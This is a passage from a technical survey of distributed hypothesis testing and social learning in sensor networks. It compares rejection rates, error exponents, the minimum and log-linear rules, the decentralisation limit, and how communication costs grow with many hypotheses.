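The finite-time bounds do not cover normally distributed data, including the data in the two-agent example. If two hypotheses predict different means, a reading far enough from both can shift the log-odds by any amount. Nedić and colleagues avoid this problem in their transmitter search by cutting off the tails of the noise. Lalitha and colleagues replace the fixed limit on log-likelihood ratios with a weaker condition. They require extreme ratios to be rare enough that the average of exp(c|x|), where x is the log-likelihood ratio, is finite for every constant c. Normal distributions and mixtures of them meet this condition.

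Their result belongs to large-deviation theory, which studies how quickly the probability of an unusual average shrinks as the number of observations grows. Suppose θ* is true, the network is fixed, strongly connected and free of cycling, and the agents' observations are independent. For a wrong hypothesis θ, let

Λ(c) = Σⱼ log E[ ( ℓⱼ(s|θ)/ℓⱼ(s|θ*) )^(cπⱼ) ],

where E is the average under the true distribution. For any shortfall ε between 0 and K(θ), the probability that the belief in θ has fallen at a rate of K(θ) − ε or less after t rounds shrinks roughly like exp(−t I), with

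I = max over c of [ c(ε − K(θ)) − Λ(c) ].

For normal data with equal variances, the maximum has a simple form:

I = ε² / ( 4 Σⱼ πⱼ² dⱼ(θ) ).

Suppose each agent has a divergence of 0.1, so the expected rejection rate is 0.1, and we ask how likely beliefs are to fall at half that rate or less. I is 0.00625 for a lone agent and 0.125 for 20 agents with equal influence, because their independent noise partly cancels. The expected rejection rate is the same in both cases, but beliefs in the larger group are much more likely to fall at close to that rate.

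The cruder bounds don't capture this effect. If no observation can shift the log-odds by more than L, they give an exponent of ε²/(2L²) for any number of agents. Lalitha and colleagues compare the two in an example with two agents and yes-or-no data. For one of the wrong hypotheses and a shortfall of 0.1, the crude exponent is about 0.003 and the exact one about 0.006. But the exact result describes only how the probability shrinks as t grows, so it doesn't specify a round by which the agents have learned, and it leaves out the start-up period.

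The analysis also shows that belief in one wrong hypothesis can fall much faster than expected because the agents are temporarily moving towards another wrong hypothesis. Moderate deviations from the expected rate mostly occur while the agents are moving towards the true hypothesis.

Cycling makes learning less steady. Two agents that swap beliefs in every round still learn at the same average rate, but the variance of their log-odds doubles because each agent counts half of the observations at full weight instead of all of them at half weight. Lalitha and colleagues found larger fluctuations when they simulated this case, and their bound for data with a limited range has half the exponent.

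### Where well-informed agents should sit

When agents have unequal influence, the rejection rate depends on which agents have the more informative data. Suppose one hypothesis is true, and two agents' divergences for a wrong one are 0.5 and 0.1. With equal influence, the rate is 0.30. If the better-informed agent has an influence of 0.7 and the other 0.3, the rate rises to 0.38. Reversing the influences lowers it to 0.22. Shahrampour and colleagues advise a designer to give the most informative signals to the most central agents, and point out that an adversary trying to delay learning would do the opposite.

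Lalitha and colleagues illustrate the network's effect with 25 agents in a 5 × 5 grid, where each agent gives equal weight to its neighbours and only one agent can distinguish the true hypothesis from the others. An agent's influence is then proportional to its number of neighbours. An interior agent has four neighbours and a corner agent has two, so the rejection rate is twice as high when the informed agent is in the interior as when it is in a corner. In their simulation, beliefs in wrong hypotheses fell fastest when the informed agent was at the centre and slowest when it was in a corner. In the long run, the centre has no advantage over the other eight interior positions, because all nine have the same influence.

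The advice is less simple when different agents reject different hypotheses, because influence then helps most when it goes to the agent that can reject the hypothesis that would otherwise survive longest. In the yes-or-no example of Lalitha and colleagues, only agent 1 can reject hypothesis P, with a divergence of 0.70, and only agent 2 can reject hypothesis Q, with a divergence of 0.016. Agent 1 is better informed and also more central, with an influence of 0.8 compared with 0.2 for agent 2. Belief in P then falls at a rate of 0.56, but belief in Q falls at only 0.0033, so cutting the odds of Q by a factor of 100 takes about 1,400 rounds. Swapping the influences reduces this to about 350 rounds, while belief in P still falls at 0.14. The slower of the two rates is highest when agent 2 has nearly 98% of the influence, even though its data are much weaker.

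A designer can use influence in this way only if some hypothesis is true for every agent. Otherwise, changing the agents' influence can also change which hypothesis they agree on.

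## How much accuracy is lost compared with pooling all the data?

The log-linear rule's rejection rate is an average over the agents, so a group can seem to learn more slowly than its best-informed member. Some researchers therefore replaced the average. Others asked whether the rejection rate is closely related to how often agents choose the wrong hypothesis.

### Taking the lowest belief

Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019), in *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning*, give each agent two beliefs. It updates its private belief βᵢ,ₜ by Bayes' rule, using only its own observations. It shares the other belief, μᵢ,ₜ, with its neighbours. In every round, the agent takes for each hypothesis the lowest value among its new private belief, its own last shared belief and its neighbours' last shared beliefs, and then rescales:

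μᵢ,ₜ₊₁(θ) ∝ min { βᵢ,ₜ₊₁(θ), μⱼ,ₜ(θ) for j = i and every neighbour j }.

If some hypothesis θ* is true for every agent, every agent's belief in a wrong hypothesis θ falls at the rate of the agent best able to reject it, which is the largest of the divergences dⱼ(θ). The proof follows a low belief through the network:

- The best-informed agent's private belief in θ falls at the rate dⱼ(θ), like that of any lone Bayesian.
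- All private and shared beliefs in θ* eventually stay above some positive number η. Taking the minimum cannot bring them below η, and rescaling only raises them, because the minima add up to at most 1.
- When an agent rescales, it divides by a sum that includes the minimum for θ*, so it divides by at least η. The best-informed agent's shared belief in θ is therefore at most its private belief divided by η.
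- A neighbour's belief in θ one round later is at most this figure divided by η again. Each further link costs one more round and one more factor of 1/η, and these constants don't affect the rate.

Beliefs can't fall faster than this, because no shared belief is ever lower than the lowest private or initial belief any agent has held.

Mitra and colleagues tested the minimum rule on five agents, of which only agent 1 had useful data. Its signal had probability 0.7 under the wrong hypothesis and 0.5 under the true one, a divergence of 0.087. Every agent learned at this rate under the minimum rule, but at only a fifth of it, 0.017, under the log-linear rule with equal influence for all agents. Adding five more agents without useful data halved the log-linear rate and left the minimum rule's rate unchanged. Mitra and colleagues called their result a strict improvement over all existing rates.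 It also seemed to mean that designers need not consider the size of the network or where the informed agents sit.

### Why the rejection rate cannot rank rules

Scala, Carpentiero and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning*, reply that anyone can obtain any rejection rate without learning anything more. Raising each belief that a rule produces to a power b, then rescaling, multiplies the log-odds by b and therefore multiplies the rejection rate by b too. With b = 2, for example, the belief (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.988, 0.012). The order of the hypotheses stays the same, so the agent makes the same decisions as before.

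In the test with five agents, raising the log-linear beliefs to the power 5 would make their rejection rate equal to the minimum rule's, and a power of 6 would make it higher. In general, with n agents, raising the beliefs to the power n multiplies the rate by n. This turns the average of the agents' divergences into their sum, which is at least as large as the largest of them. The uninformed agents therefore make the group's beliefs less extreme without removing any evidence.

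Scala and colleagues describe three paradoxes that arise from using the rejection rate to measure performance. The first is that discarding detail seems to do no harm. Suppose ten agents have normally distributed readings with variance 1, and the mean is 0 under one hypothesis and 1 under the other. Each agent's divergence is 0.5, so a Bayesian with all the data has a rejection rate of 5. If each agent records only whether a reading is above or below 0.5, its divergence drops to 0.309, which is also the log-linear rate. Raising these beliefs to the power 17 gives a rate of 5.3, which appears better than the Bayesian's rate with the full readings.

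The second paradox is that ignoring agents seems to help, because the log-linear rate is highest when the agent with the largest divergence has all the influence and everyone else's data are discarded. The third is that the exact Bayesian posterior does worse than infinitely many distorted versions of it, even though it is the most accurate description of what the data support.

The rate is misleading because it is a long-run average of the log-odds and doesn't measure how much they fluctuate. Raising beliefs to a power increases both the average and the fluctuations. In every run, a belief with a higher rate eventually becomes the more extreme one, but the time this takes varies. Scala and colleagues show two runs, in which it took about 25 and about 130 rounds. Before then, the exaggerated belief in the truth was sometimes close to zero.

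The rejection rate still correctly describes how beliefs behave, but it can't show that one rule is better than another. This also applies to earlier comparisons of the linear and log-linear rules.

### Comparing rules by how often they err

A sounder measure is the error probability, the chance that an agent's most believed hypothesis is wrong. The benchmark is a centralised system that receives every agent's data, applies Bayes' rule with the correct prior and chooses the most probable hypothesis, because no other method has a lower error probability.

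Scala and colleagues simulated a problem with three hypotheses, with prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Each observation consisted of five normally distributed numbers with variance 1 and a mean of 0, 0.05 or 0.1, depending on the hypothesis. Over 1,000 runs, the error probability fell far more slowly with arithmetic averaging than with the log-linear rule. The minimum rule also did worse than the log-linear rule at essentially every point in time.

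The minimum rule can favour a different hypothesis from the pooled data. Suppose one agent's data favour A by 3 to 1 and two other agents' data each favour B by 2 to 1. If the data are independent, the combined odds are 4 to 3 in favour of B. A geometric average with equal weights also favours B. But the lowest belief in A is 1/3 and the lowest belief in B is 1/4, so the minimum rule favours A by 4 to 3. The rule uses only the lowest belief in each hypothesis, so it can't add up weaker evidence from several agents.

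Scala and colleagues also tried a star in which only the centre had useful data, which should suit the minimum rule because there is no need to add up evidence from different agents. The centre did as well as the centralised system, but the outer agents did not. With Metropolis weights and suitable initial beliefs, the log-linear rule would match the centralised system at every agent, because after one exchange every agent gives the centre's observations a weight of 1/n.

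The minimum rule is still useful because it needs no weights, so unequal influence isn't a problem, and it works on changing networks as long as the links in each block of rounds together connect all the agents. A fixed network doesn't have to connect all the agents, as long as, for every pair of hypotheses, each agent that can't distinguish them can receive information, directly or through others, from one that can. Mitra and colleagues show that no method can learn under a weaker condition when agents' observations are independent. In the earlier example, the receiver's belief stayed around 0.68 because it listened to uninformed senders. Under the minimum rule, its private evidence would make it certain. Later versions of the rule reduce the number of messages or tolerate dishonest agents.

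The main restriction of the minimum rule is that it generally needs one hypothesis to be true for every agent. Under misspecification, an agent's private data can lower its belief in the group's best hypothesis, and taking the minimum spreads that low belief to every agent.

### Error exponents and unequal influence

For the rules compared here, the error probability falls roughly like exp(−Et), where E is the error exponent. Unlike the rejection rate, E doesn't change when we raise all beliefs to a power.

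The exponent has a simple form for two hypotheses that predict normal distributions with different means and the same variance. Write Δⱼ for agent j's divergence. Agent j's evidence in one round, measured in log-odds for the true hypothesis, is then normally distributed with mean Δⱼ and variance 2Δⱼ. Under the log-linear rule, the long-run weight on this evidence is the agent's influence πⱼ, which gives

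E = ( Σⱼ πⱼ Δⱼ )² / ( 4 Σⱼ πⱼ² Δⱼ ).

When all agents have equal influence, this exponent is a quarter of the sum of the divergences, the same as for the centralised system. The log-linear rule divides all the evidence by n, but that doesn't change which hypothesis the evidence favours. The two exponents also match for other distributions if the weights are doubly stochastic and the agents' observations are independent of one another. If the observations are dependent, a centralised system can exploit the dependence, but agents that know only their own models can't.

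Unequal influence lowers the exponent. The earlier example of two agents with divergences of 0.5 and 0.1 shows how badly the rejection rate can mislead a designer. For normal data, the figures are as follows:

| Influence of better-informed agent | Influence of other agent | Rejection rate | Error exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.150 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.142 |
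| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 |

The rejection rate keeps rising as the better-informed agent gains influence, but the exponent is highest when the agents have equal influence. If influence has to be unequal, it is better to give the larger share to the better-informed agent, as Shahrampour and colleagues advised.

When all agents have equally good data, the formula becomes Δ/(4 Σⱼ πⱼ²), so in the long run the group does as well as 1/Σⱼ πⱼ² agents with equal influence. The star studied by Shahrampour and colleagues spreads information quickly, but its centre has half of the influence, so the group's exponent is that of about four equally influential agents even if there are 100.

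Agents that know their own influence can correct for it here too. Bordignon, Kayaalp and colleagues (2023), in *Social Learning with Non-Bayesian Local Updates*, proposed changing how agents use their own data as well as how they pool beliefs. The resulting rule is called NB², for "doubly non-Bayesian". Each agent raises its likelihood to the power 1/πᵢ before multiplying:

μᵢ,ₜ(θ) ∝ Πⱼ [ μⱼ,ₜ₋₁(θ) · ℓⱼ(sⱼ,ₜ|θ)^(1/πⱼ) ]^aᵢⱼ.

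The power cancels the agent's influence, so every agent's log-odds approach the sum of all the evidence. *On the Price of Decentralization in Decentralized Detection* (Huang and Wang, 2024) proves that powers proportional to 1/πᵢ restore the centralised exponent, whatever the constant of proportionality. The power 1/(nπᵢ), which corrects the group's answer under misspecification, therefore restores it too.

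Huang and Wang also show how agents can estimate their influence without a map of the network. Each agent starts with a positive number. In every round, it divides its number among itself and the agents it listens to, in proportion to the weights it gives them, and adds up the shares it receives. Agent i's number approaches πᵢ times the total of the starting numbers. That total is the same for every agent, so this extra factor does no harm. Agents must send messages to those they listen to, so the method doesn't work over strictly one-way links.

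In simulations with 1,000 random networks of 50 agents, the error probability fell much faster under the corrected rule than under the original. Agents that estimated their influence while learning did almost as well as agents that knew it from the start. If agents stop estimating after a few rounds, they permanently lose a small part of the error exponent. Huang and Wang conjecture that agents that keep refining their estimates avoid this loss.

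The correction cannot recover the data of an agent with no influence, such as one that no other agent listens to, whatever power is used. It also fails when beliefs cycle between agents. If two agents swap beliefs in every round, each has only half of the observations, so their exponent is half of the centralised one.

### The exact loss for normal data

Two methods with the same exponent can still have very different error probabilities. If one errs with probability e⁻ᵗ and the other with probability 100e⁻ᵗ, both have an exponent of 1, but the second always errs 100 times as often. Huang and Wang proved that decentralisation multiplies the error probability by at most a constant factor, but their bound left open whether any increase is unavoidable.

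For two hypotheses with normal data, Scala and colleagues found the exact factor. It holds for the log-linear rule with doubly stochastic weights and for NB² with any fixed, strongly connected network free of cycling. In the long run, agent i's error probability divided by that of the centralised system approaches

exp(εᵢ) · cosh( (ξ − cξ₀)/2 ).

The first part is the cost of slow communication, with

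εᵢ = ¼ Σ_τ Σⱼ ( [A^τ]ᵢⱼ/πⱼ − 1 )² Δⱼ, where τ runs from 1 to infinity.

Here [A^τ]ᵢⱼ is the weight that an observation by agent j has at agent i after τ exchanges. If it equals πⱼ, the observation has its proper weight and contributes nothing to εᵢ. In a fully connected network with weights of 1/n, this happens after a single exchange, so εᵢ is zero. In most networks it takes much longer, so the most recent observations always have the wrong weights. They become a smaller share of the data over time, but the amount of evidence affected stays the same, and a fixed loss of evidence multiplies the error probability by a fixed factor.

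Decisions differ in this respect from estimates of a quantity such as a temperature. An estimate's accuracy is usually measured by its average squared error, which a fixed number of misweighted readings hardly affects once there are enough others.

Scala and colleagues calculated εᵢ for ten agents with Metropolis weights and very weak data (means of 0 and 0.1, variance of 1). It ranged from 0.038 for a well-connected agent, which errs 4% more often than the centralised system, to 0.382 for an agent at the edge, which errs 47% more often. They then removed one link and made a loop of five agents one-way. Under NB², εᵢ rose from 0.038 to 0.117 for the well-connected agent but fell from 0.382 to 0.309 for the agent at the edge. The spectral gap can't capture these differences between agents, because it is a single number for the whole network.

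The second part of the factor is the loss in accuracy from starting with the wrong beliefs. The function cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2 is 1 when x is zero and larger otherwise. Here ξ is the logarithm of the true prior odds between the two hypotheses, and ξ₀ is the influence-weighted average of the agents' initial log-odds. The constant c is 1 for NB² and n for the log-linear rule.

With c = n, agents using the log-linear rule can lose accuracy by starting from the correct prior. The rule divides the evidence by n but leaves the prior at full strength, so the prior counts n times too much. For example, with ten agents and a true prior of 0.65 against 0.35, the agents decide as if the prior odds were 1.86¹⁰ to 1, or about 490 to 1, instead of 1.86 to 1. In the long run they err about eight times as often as they would with a correctly weighted prior, which is consistent with the roughly tenfold gap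 in the simulations. If they started from equal beliefs instead, they would err only 5% more often than with a correctly weighted prior.

To correct this, each agent can start from the prior raised to the power 1/n and rescaled to sum to 1, which is about (0.515, 0.485) in this example. Each agent then contributes a tenth of the prior's weight, so the prior is counted once in total.

The same scaling makes agents using the log-linear rule underconfident. If the combined evidence supports odds of 1,000 to 1, ten agents with equal influence end up at about 2 to 1, a belief of 0.67. They choose the right hypothesis just as often as they would with the full odds, but anyone who reads 0.67 as a probability will underestimate the strength of the group's evidence. Under NB², beliefs are on the same scale as the centralised posterior.

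### A limit for every decentralised method

Carpentiero, Scala and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* that part of the factor exp(εᵢ) is unavoidable, even if the agents replace averaging with a better rule. They assume that in each round every agent makes one observation and then exchanges messages with its neighbours once, so information travels one link per round. Let hᵢⱼ be one less than the number of links on the shortest path from agent j to agent i, with hᵢᵢ = 0. After t rounds, agent i can know at most the first t − hᵢⱼ observations of agent j.

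Every message is some function of observations, and no function of data contains more information than the data. So the best that agent i can possibly do is to have all of these observations and apply Bayes' rule to them. For two hypotheses with normal data, the error probability of this ideal agent, divided by that of the centralised system, approaches

exp( ¼ Σⱼ hᵢⱼ Δⱼ ).

No other decentralised method does better. The theorem also covers other continuous distributions that meet some regularity conditions, with Δⱼ/4 replaced by agent j's contribution to the error exponent. With more than two hypotheses, the pairs that are hardest to distinguish determine the loss.

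Suppose ten agents form a path and each has a divergence of Δ = 0.5. The agent at one end has its own latest observation and its neighbour's. It is missing one observation from the next agent, two from the one after that, and so on up to eight from the agent at the far end, for a total of 36. Each missing observation multiplies the error probability by exp(0.125), or about 1.13, so all 36 multiply it by exp(4.5), or about 90. An agent in the middle is missing only 16 observations, so its factor is exp(2), or about 7.4.

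The end agent's factor of 90 amounts to a lag of only a few rounds, because the centralised system's error probability falls so quickly. The centralised exponent is 10 × 0.5/4 = 1.25 per round, so the end agent lags by 4.5/1.25 = 3.6 rounds and the middle agent by 2/1.25 = 1.6 rounds. Carpentiero and colleagues call this lag the learning delay. It is an average of the hᵢⱼ, weighted by how much each agent contributes to the exponent, and a plain average when all agents have equally good data. If Δ were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the end agent's factor would be only 1.6, but its delay would still be 3.6 rounds.

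The ideal end agent doesn't catch up over time, because the centralised system keeps collecting data too. After 13 rounds, the centralised system's error probability is about 6 in a billion, and the end agent's is about 6 in ten million. The end agent can reach 6 in a billion a few rounds later, but by then the centralised system's error probability is even lower.

How fast the delay grows with the number of agents, n, depends on the network's shape. On a one-way ring, the delay is (n − 1)(n − 2)/(2n), which is 23.5 rounds for 50 agents and about 500 for 1,000. In a random network with just enough links to connect everyone, it grows only logarithmically. Carpentiero and colleagues' approximation gives about 1.8 rounds for 50 agents and 2.6 for 1,000.

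An agent's loss also depends on who its neighbours are. In another example, only 5 of 50 agents could distinguish the two most similar of three hypotheses. One agent's loss was much smaller when those five were its neighbours than when they were far away.

### How close averaging comes to the limit

The log-linear rule does not reach the limit. In the formula for εᵢ, an observation that has not yet arrived has weight zero, so its squared term is 1. These terms add up to the unavoidable loss, and observations that have arrived but don't yet have the right weight add more.

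On the path of ten agents with Metropolis weights, this extra loss is large. The end agent gives its own latest observation a weight of 2/3 instead of the correct 1/10, and the excess takes many rounds to diffuse along the path. The formula gives εᵢ = 45.8 for the end agent, compared with the unavoidable 4.5. Its long-run error probability is therefore about 10²⁰ times that of the centralised system, equivalent to a delay of 37 rounds.

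That figure applies only after the error probability has become far too small to matter. For normal data, we can also calculate the exact number of rounds that each method needs to reach a more ordinary level of accuracy, if the two hypotheses are equally probable at the start:

| Method | Error below 1% | Error below one in a million | Delay in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised system | 3 rounds | 10 rounds | none |
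| Best decentralised method, middle agent | 4 | 11 | 1.6 |
| Best decentralised method, end agent | 6 | 13 | 3.6 |
| Log-linear rule, middle agent | 5 | 14 | 7.8 |
| Log-linear rule, end agent | 8 | 22 | 36.7 |

To reach an error probability of 1%, the end agent needs eight rounds with the log-linear rule and six with the best possible method. Most of the agent's disadvantage comes from the distance that information has to travel. The accuracy lost through averaging matters only if the agents need to be extremely reliable.

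Similarly, for the ten agents with weak data that Scala and colleagues studied, εᵢ values of 0.038 and 0.382 correspond to delays of about 3 and 31 rounds, but even the centralised system needs about 220 rounds to bring its error probability below 1%.

### What it takes to reach the limit

Agents can reach the limit by relaying evidence instead of averaging it. In every round, each agent calculates the m likelihoods of its new observation, labels them with its name and the round, and sends them to its neighbours. It also passes on those it received in the previous round. Each agent multiplies each labelled set into its belief exactly once.

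The agents don't need to know each other's models or see each other's raw data. They also avoid the intractable part of full Bayesian reasoning, because they receive the evidence itself, with labels that let them tell what they have already counted.

Sharing likelihoods requires longer messages and more memory than sharing beliefs. Once the network is running, each agent receives every other agent's new likelihoods in every round, so it has to store and forward up to n sets of m numbers, while an agent that shares beliefs sends one set. In the transmitter search with 20 sensors and 10,000 grid points, that is up to 200,000 numbers per message instead of 10,000. Each agent also needs a unique name and a record of which observations it has already counted. Carpentiero and colleagues note that agents could instead send the ratios of the likelihoods to that of one reference hypothesis, but this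 saves only one number per set.

On a path or any other network without loops, agents can reach the limit with much smaller messages. Each agent sends each neighbour the total log-likelihoods of its own observations and those reported by its other neighbours. No observation can then arrive twice, so the agents need no labels, and each message contains only m numbers.

In a network with loops, the same evidence can reach an agent by several routes, so agents need labels or some substitute to avoid counting it more than once. Methods between relaying everything and repeatedly overwriting a single belief may recover most of the lost accuracy with only slightly longer messages. Carpentiero and colleagues leave open how low the error probability can go for a given amount of memory and communication.

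## What grows when there are many hypotheses?

The amount that agents send, store and compute in each round grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses, m. With 10,000 grid points, for example, each sensor sends 10,000 numbers per message, even under the log-linear rule. The number of observations the agents need grows only in proportion to log m. A finer grid also requires them to distinguish hypotheses that are more alike. Adding unknowns makes m grow very quickly, because the numbers of possible values for each unknown multiply.

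### Messages, memory and computation

A computer usually stores a belief as an 8-byte number, so the beliefs about 10,000 hypotheses take up 80 kB. An agent sends this much over every link in every round. If each of 20 sensors has four neighbours, the network carries 6.4 MB per round. A low-power radio that transmits 250 kilobits per second needs about 2.6 seconds for a single message. Agents that use Metropolis weights on a changing network also send their number of neighbours, so Nedić and colleagues count m + 1 numbers per message for m hypotheses.

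Memory grows in the same way. An agent needs m numbers for its own beliefs and another m for a running weighted total of its neighbours' log-beliefs, which it can update as each message arrives. It also needs m likelihoods for every observation. A sensor that reads only "near" or "far" can calculate these in advance and store them in a table of 2m numbers, but it still has to update m beliefs in every round.

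### Ruling out every wrong hypothesis at once

The number of observations grows much more slowly, because each reading provides evidence about all the hypotheses. Suppose the chance that a particular wrong hypothesis is still ahead of the true one after t rounds is at most exp(−Et). The chance that at least one of the m − 1 wrong hypotheses is ahead is then at most the sum of the individual chances, (m − 1) exp(−Et). This step is called a union bound. The sum falls below ρ once

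t ≥ log( (m − 1)/ρ ) / E.

With E = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, this takes 30 rounds for 2 hypotheses and 122 for 10,000. Each further tenfold increase in m adds 23 rounds.

Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. Three sensors that read only "near" or "far" can produce 8 different sets of readings in one round and 8ᵗ in t rounds. Four rounds allow only 4,096 different sets, too few to distinguish 10,000 hypotheses, so the sensors need at least five rounds.

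In the finite-time bound of Shahrampour and colleagues, m appears in two places. The noise term contains log(m/ρ) because the proof uses a union bound, which allows each hypothesis only a share ρ/m of the total failure probability. The separate term log m allows for the total belief in wrong hypotheses being up to m times the largest single one. With the earlier figures for three sensors, and the smallest rejection rate held at 0.1, the bound compares with the size of a message as follows:

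| Hypotheses | One message | Rounds until the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 bytes | 6,100 |
| 10,000 | 80 kB | 15,400 |
| 2³⁰, about a billion | 8.6 GB | 28,000 |

Shahrampour and colleagues also bound the KL divergence of an agent's belief from that of an expert who receives all the data, summed over T rounds. The bound grows only with the logarithms of m and T. The dependence on T comes from another union bound, over rounds.

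The bound of Nedić and colleagues has no m in its waiting time N(ρ). Their tutorial presents the two bounds one after the other, which can give the impression that the second avoids the log m cost. It does not. The m is missing only because the proof, as noted earlier, covers one agent, one wrong hypothesis and one round at a time. A union bound over agents and hypotheses replaces log(1/ρ) in N(ρ) by log(n(m − 1)/ρ). For three sensors and 10,000 hypotheses, with the same figures as before, the wait depends on what the guarantee covers:

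| Covered by the guarantee | Rounds to wait |
|---|---|
| One agent, one wrong hypothesis, one round | 12,700 |
| One agent, one wrong hypothesis, all later rounds | 48,000 |
| All agents and wrong hypotheses, one round | 56,400 |
| All agents and wrong hypotheses, all later rounds | 91,900 |

The gap in the proof is therefore easy to repair, and the repaired theorem still depends only on log m.

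On a grid, the number of rounds can grow even more slowly than log m. The union bound covers the case where every wrong hypothesis is as hard to reject as the hardest one, but agents reject distant grid points long before the nearest ones. If the sensors search a field four times as large with the same spacing, m quadruples, but the correct point still has only four nearest neighbors, so the number of rounds barely changes.

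### Finer grids

Making the grid finer slows learning because it brings the best hypothesis and its rivals closer together. Suppose the transmitter is exactly on a grid point, and each sensor's distance reading has normal noise with variance σ². The divergence for another point is the squared difference between the two predicted distances, divided by 2σ². For neighbouring points, the predicted distances differ by an amount roughly proportional to the spacing h, so the divergence is roughly proportional to h². Halving the spacing cuts the divergence to about a quarter, and the agents need about four times as many rounds to reach the same error probability.

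In two dimensions, halving the spacing also gives four times as many hypotheses, so each message is four times as long. The total traffic rises sixteenfold. For example, suppose 20 sensors surround a field of 100 by 100 metres and their readings have a standard deviation of 5 metres. If we ignore the time that information takes to travel, the cost of finding the right grid point with 95% probability is roughly:

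| Spacing | Hypotheses | Sum of divergences for nearest rival | Rounds | Total data per link, each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2,500 | 0.8 | 13 | 0.26 MB |
| 1 m | 10,000 | 0.2 | 50 | 4 MB |
| 0.5 m | 40,000 | 0.05 | 200 | 64 MB |
| 0.25 m | 160,000 | 0.0125 | 800 | 1 GB |

The same refinement multiplies traffic by 8 on a line and by 32 in three dimensions.

A central computer with all the data would also need four times as many rounds. The error in an average of t readings shrinks like 1/√t, so doubling the precision takes four times the data. The sixteenfold rise in traffic comes from listing the hypotheses and sending the whole list in every round.

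The guarantee of Nedić and colleagues suggests an even steeper rise. N(ρ) is proportional to 1/γ₂², so halving the grid spacing multiplies N(ρ) by 16 instead of 4. The rise is steeper because the proof allows for shifts in the log-odds that are as large on a fine grid as on a coarse one.

If the transmitter is between grid points, the two best hypotheses can be almost equally good. When it is 40% of the way from one point to the next, the gap between their sums is only a fifth of what it would be with the transmitter on a grid point. The noise in each reading is as large as before, so identifying the better hypothesis takes about 25 (5²) times as long. In practice this delay may not matter, since both points give nearly the same location.

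### Several unknowns at once

The list grows fastest when the agents have to answer several questions together. Thirty yes-or-no questions have 2³⁰ possible sets of answers, so a single message in the first table takes up 8.6 GB.

Agents can avoid this when each observation concerns only one of the questions. In a simulation by Lalitha and colleagues, sensors locate a target in three-dimensional space, and each sensor can determine only which of four intervals the target is in along one axis. Lalitha and colleagues list all 4³ = 64 joint hypotheses, but with the log-linear rule each agent could reach exactly the same conclusions by keeping three separate beliefs of four numbers each, or 12 numbers in total.

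Suppose each hypothesis has the form (x, y, z) and every agent's initial belief is a product p(x) q(y) r(z). A weighted geometric average of such products is also a product, and multiplying it by a likelihood that depends only on x changes only the first factor. The beliefs therefore remain products in every round, so the agents can run the log-linear rule separately for each axis.

The linear rule doesn't preserve products. Suppose agent 1 gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on each of two questions, agent 2 gives it 0.1 on each, and both agents treat the questions as independent. Their beliefs that both answers are "yes" are 0.81 and 0.01, which average to 0.41. But their average belief in "yes" on each question is 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. Arithmetic averaging creates a dependence between the questions that neither agent believed in. Geometric averaging avoids this and gives 0.25.

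Splitting fails when one observation depends on several unknowns. In the transmitter search, for example, a distance sensor's reading places the transmitter on a ring. Separate beliefs about the horizontal and vertical coordinates can't describe a ring, so the 10,000 grid points don't reduce to 100 values for each.

Agents that keep only a separate belief about each question lose what they have learned about how the answers are related. Suppose agent 1's sensor indicates whether two yes-or-no questions, A and B, have the same answer, and it is right 80% of the time. After ten readings of "same", the odds that the answers match are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1. But agent 1's separate beliefs about A and B are still 0.5 each, because "both yes" and "both no" remain equally probable. If agent 1 then learns from agent 2 that the answer to A is yes, a joint belief lets it conclude that the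 answer to B is almost certainly yes too. With only the two separate beliefs, agent 1 can't use the ten readings, and its belief about B stays at 0.5.

Agent 1 could keep this information in a four-number table for the pair A and B instead of a full joint list. More generally, if every observation depends on at most two questions, each log-belief is a sum of entries from such tables, plus a constant. Under the log-linear rule, agents can average the tables entry by entry. Thirty questions form 435 pairs, so a message needs at most 1,740 numbers, or 14 kB instead of 8.6 GB.

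The tables reduce how much data agents have to send, but to find its belief in one answer, an agent still has to add up its beliefs in all the joint hypotheses that contain that answer. *Optimization of the Belief-Propagation Algorithm for Distributed Detection by Linear Data-Fusion Techniques* (2019) notes that this work grows prohibitively with the number of variables. Belief propagation, which works along the links between questions one at a time, computes these sums exactly if the links form a chain or a tree, but generally only approximates them if the links form loops.

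Dependence can also be useful. In *Robust Probabilistic Inference in Distributed Systems* (2012), sensors estimate temperatures, which are correlated between nearby places. Using these correlations removes an expected 44% of the bias in the sensors' estimates, and more in a denser network. Sensors that treated each temperature as a separate problem would lose this correction.

Another approach has each agent estimate only the unknowns that concern it. In *Factor Graphs for Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021), a robot keeps a joint belief about its own position and the landmarks it shares with its neighbours, but not about distant robots' positions. In *Marginal Density Averaging for Distributed Node Localization from Local Edge Measurements*, Paritosh, Atanasov and Martinez restrict each agent to its own and its neighbours' positions and require neighbours' estimates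 to be consistent. The size of an agent's problem then depends on how many neighbours it has, not on the size of the network.

This division is not always exact. *Scalable Factor Graph-Based Heterogeneous Bayesian DDF for Dynamic Systems* (2024) describes what happens when moving robots discard their old positions to save memory. If two unknowns both depend on an old position, removing it makes them depend directly on each other. If one of them belongs to another robot, the first robot can't see the new dependence and can't simply set it to zero, so the robots have to approximate.

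### Deleting hypotheses early

After a few hundred rounds, most grid points usually have negligible beliefs, and deleting them would reduce communication, memory and computation. *A Communication-Efficient Algorithm for Exponentially Fast Non-Bayesian Learning in Networks* (2019) points out that agents with informative data can eliminate some false hypotheses exponentially fast.

If one hypothesis is exactly true, a lone Bayesian agent can safely delete hypotheses that have become very unlikely. Suppose it starts with equal beliefs in m hypotheses and deletes any whose belief falls below ρ/m. The probability that it ever deletes the true one is at most ρ, because the likelihood ratio of a wrong hypothesis to the true one always has an average of at most 1 and so rarely becomes very large. If n agents each delete hypotheses based on their own data and share the deletions, their risks add up,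 so the cut-off has to be ρ/(nm) to keep the total risk at most ρ. For 20 sensors, 10,000 hypotheses and ρ = 0.05, the cut-off is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

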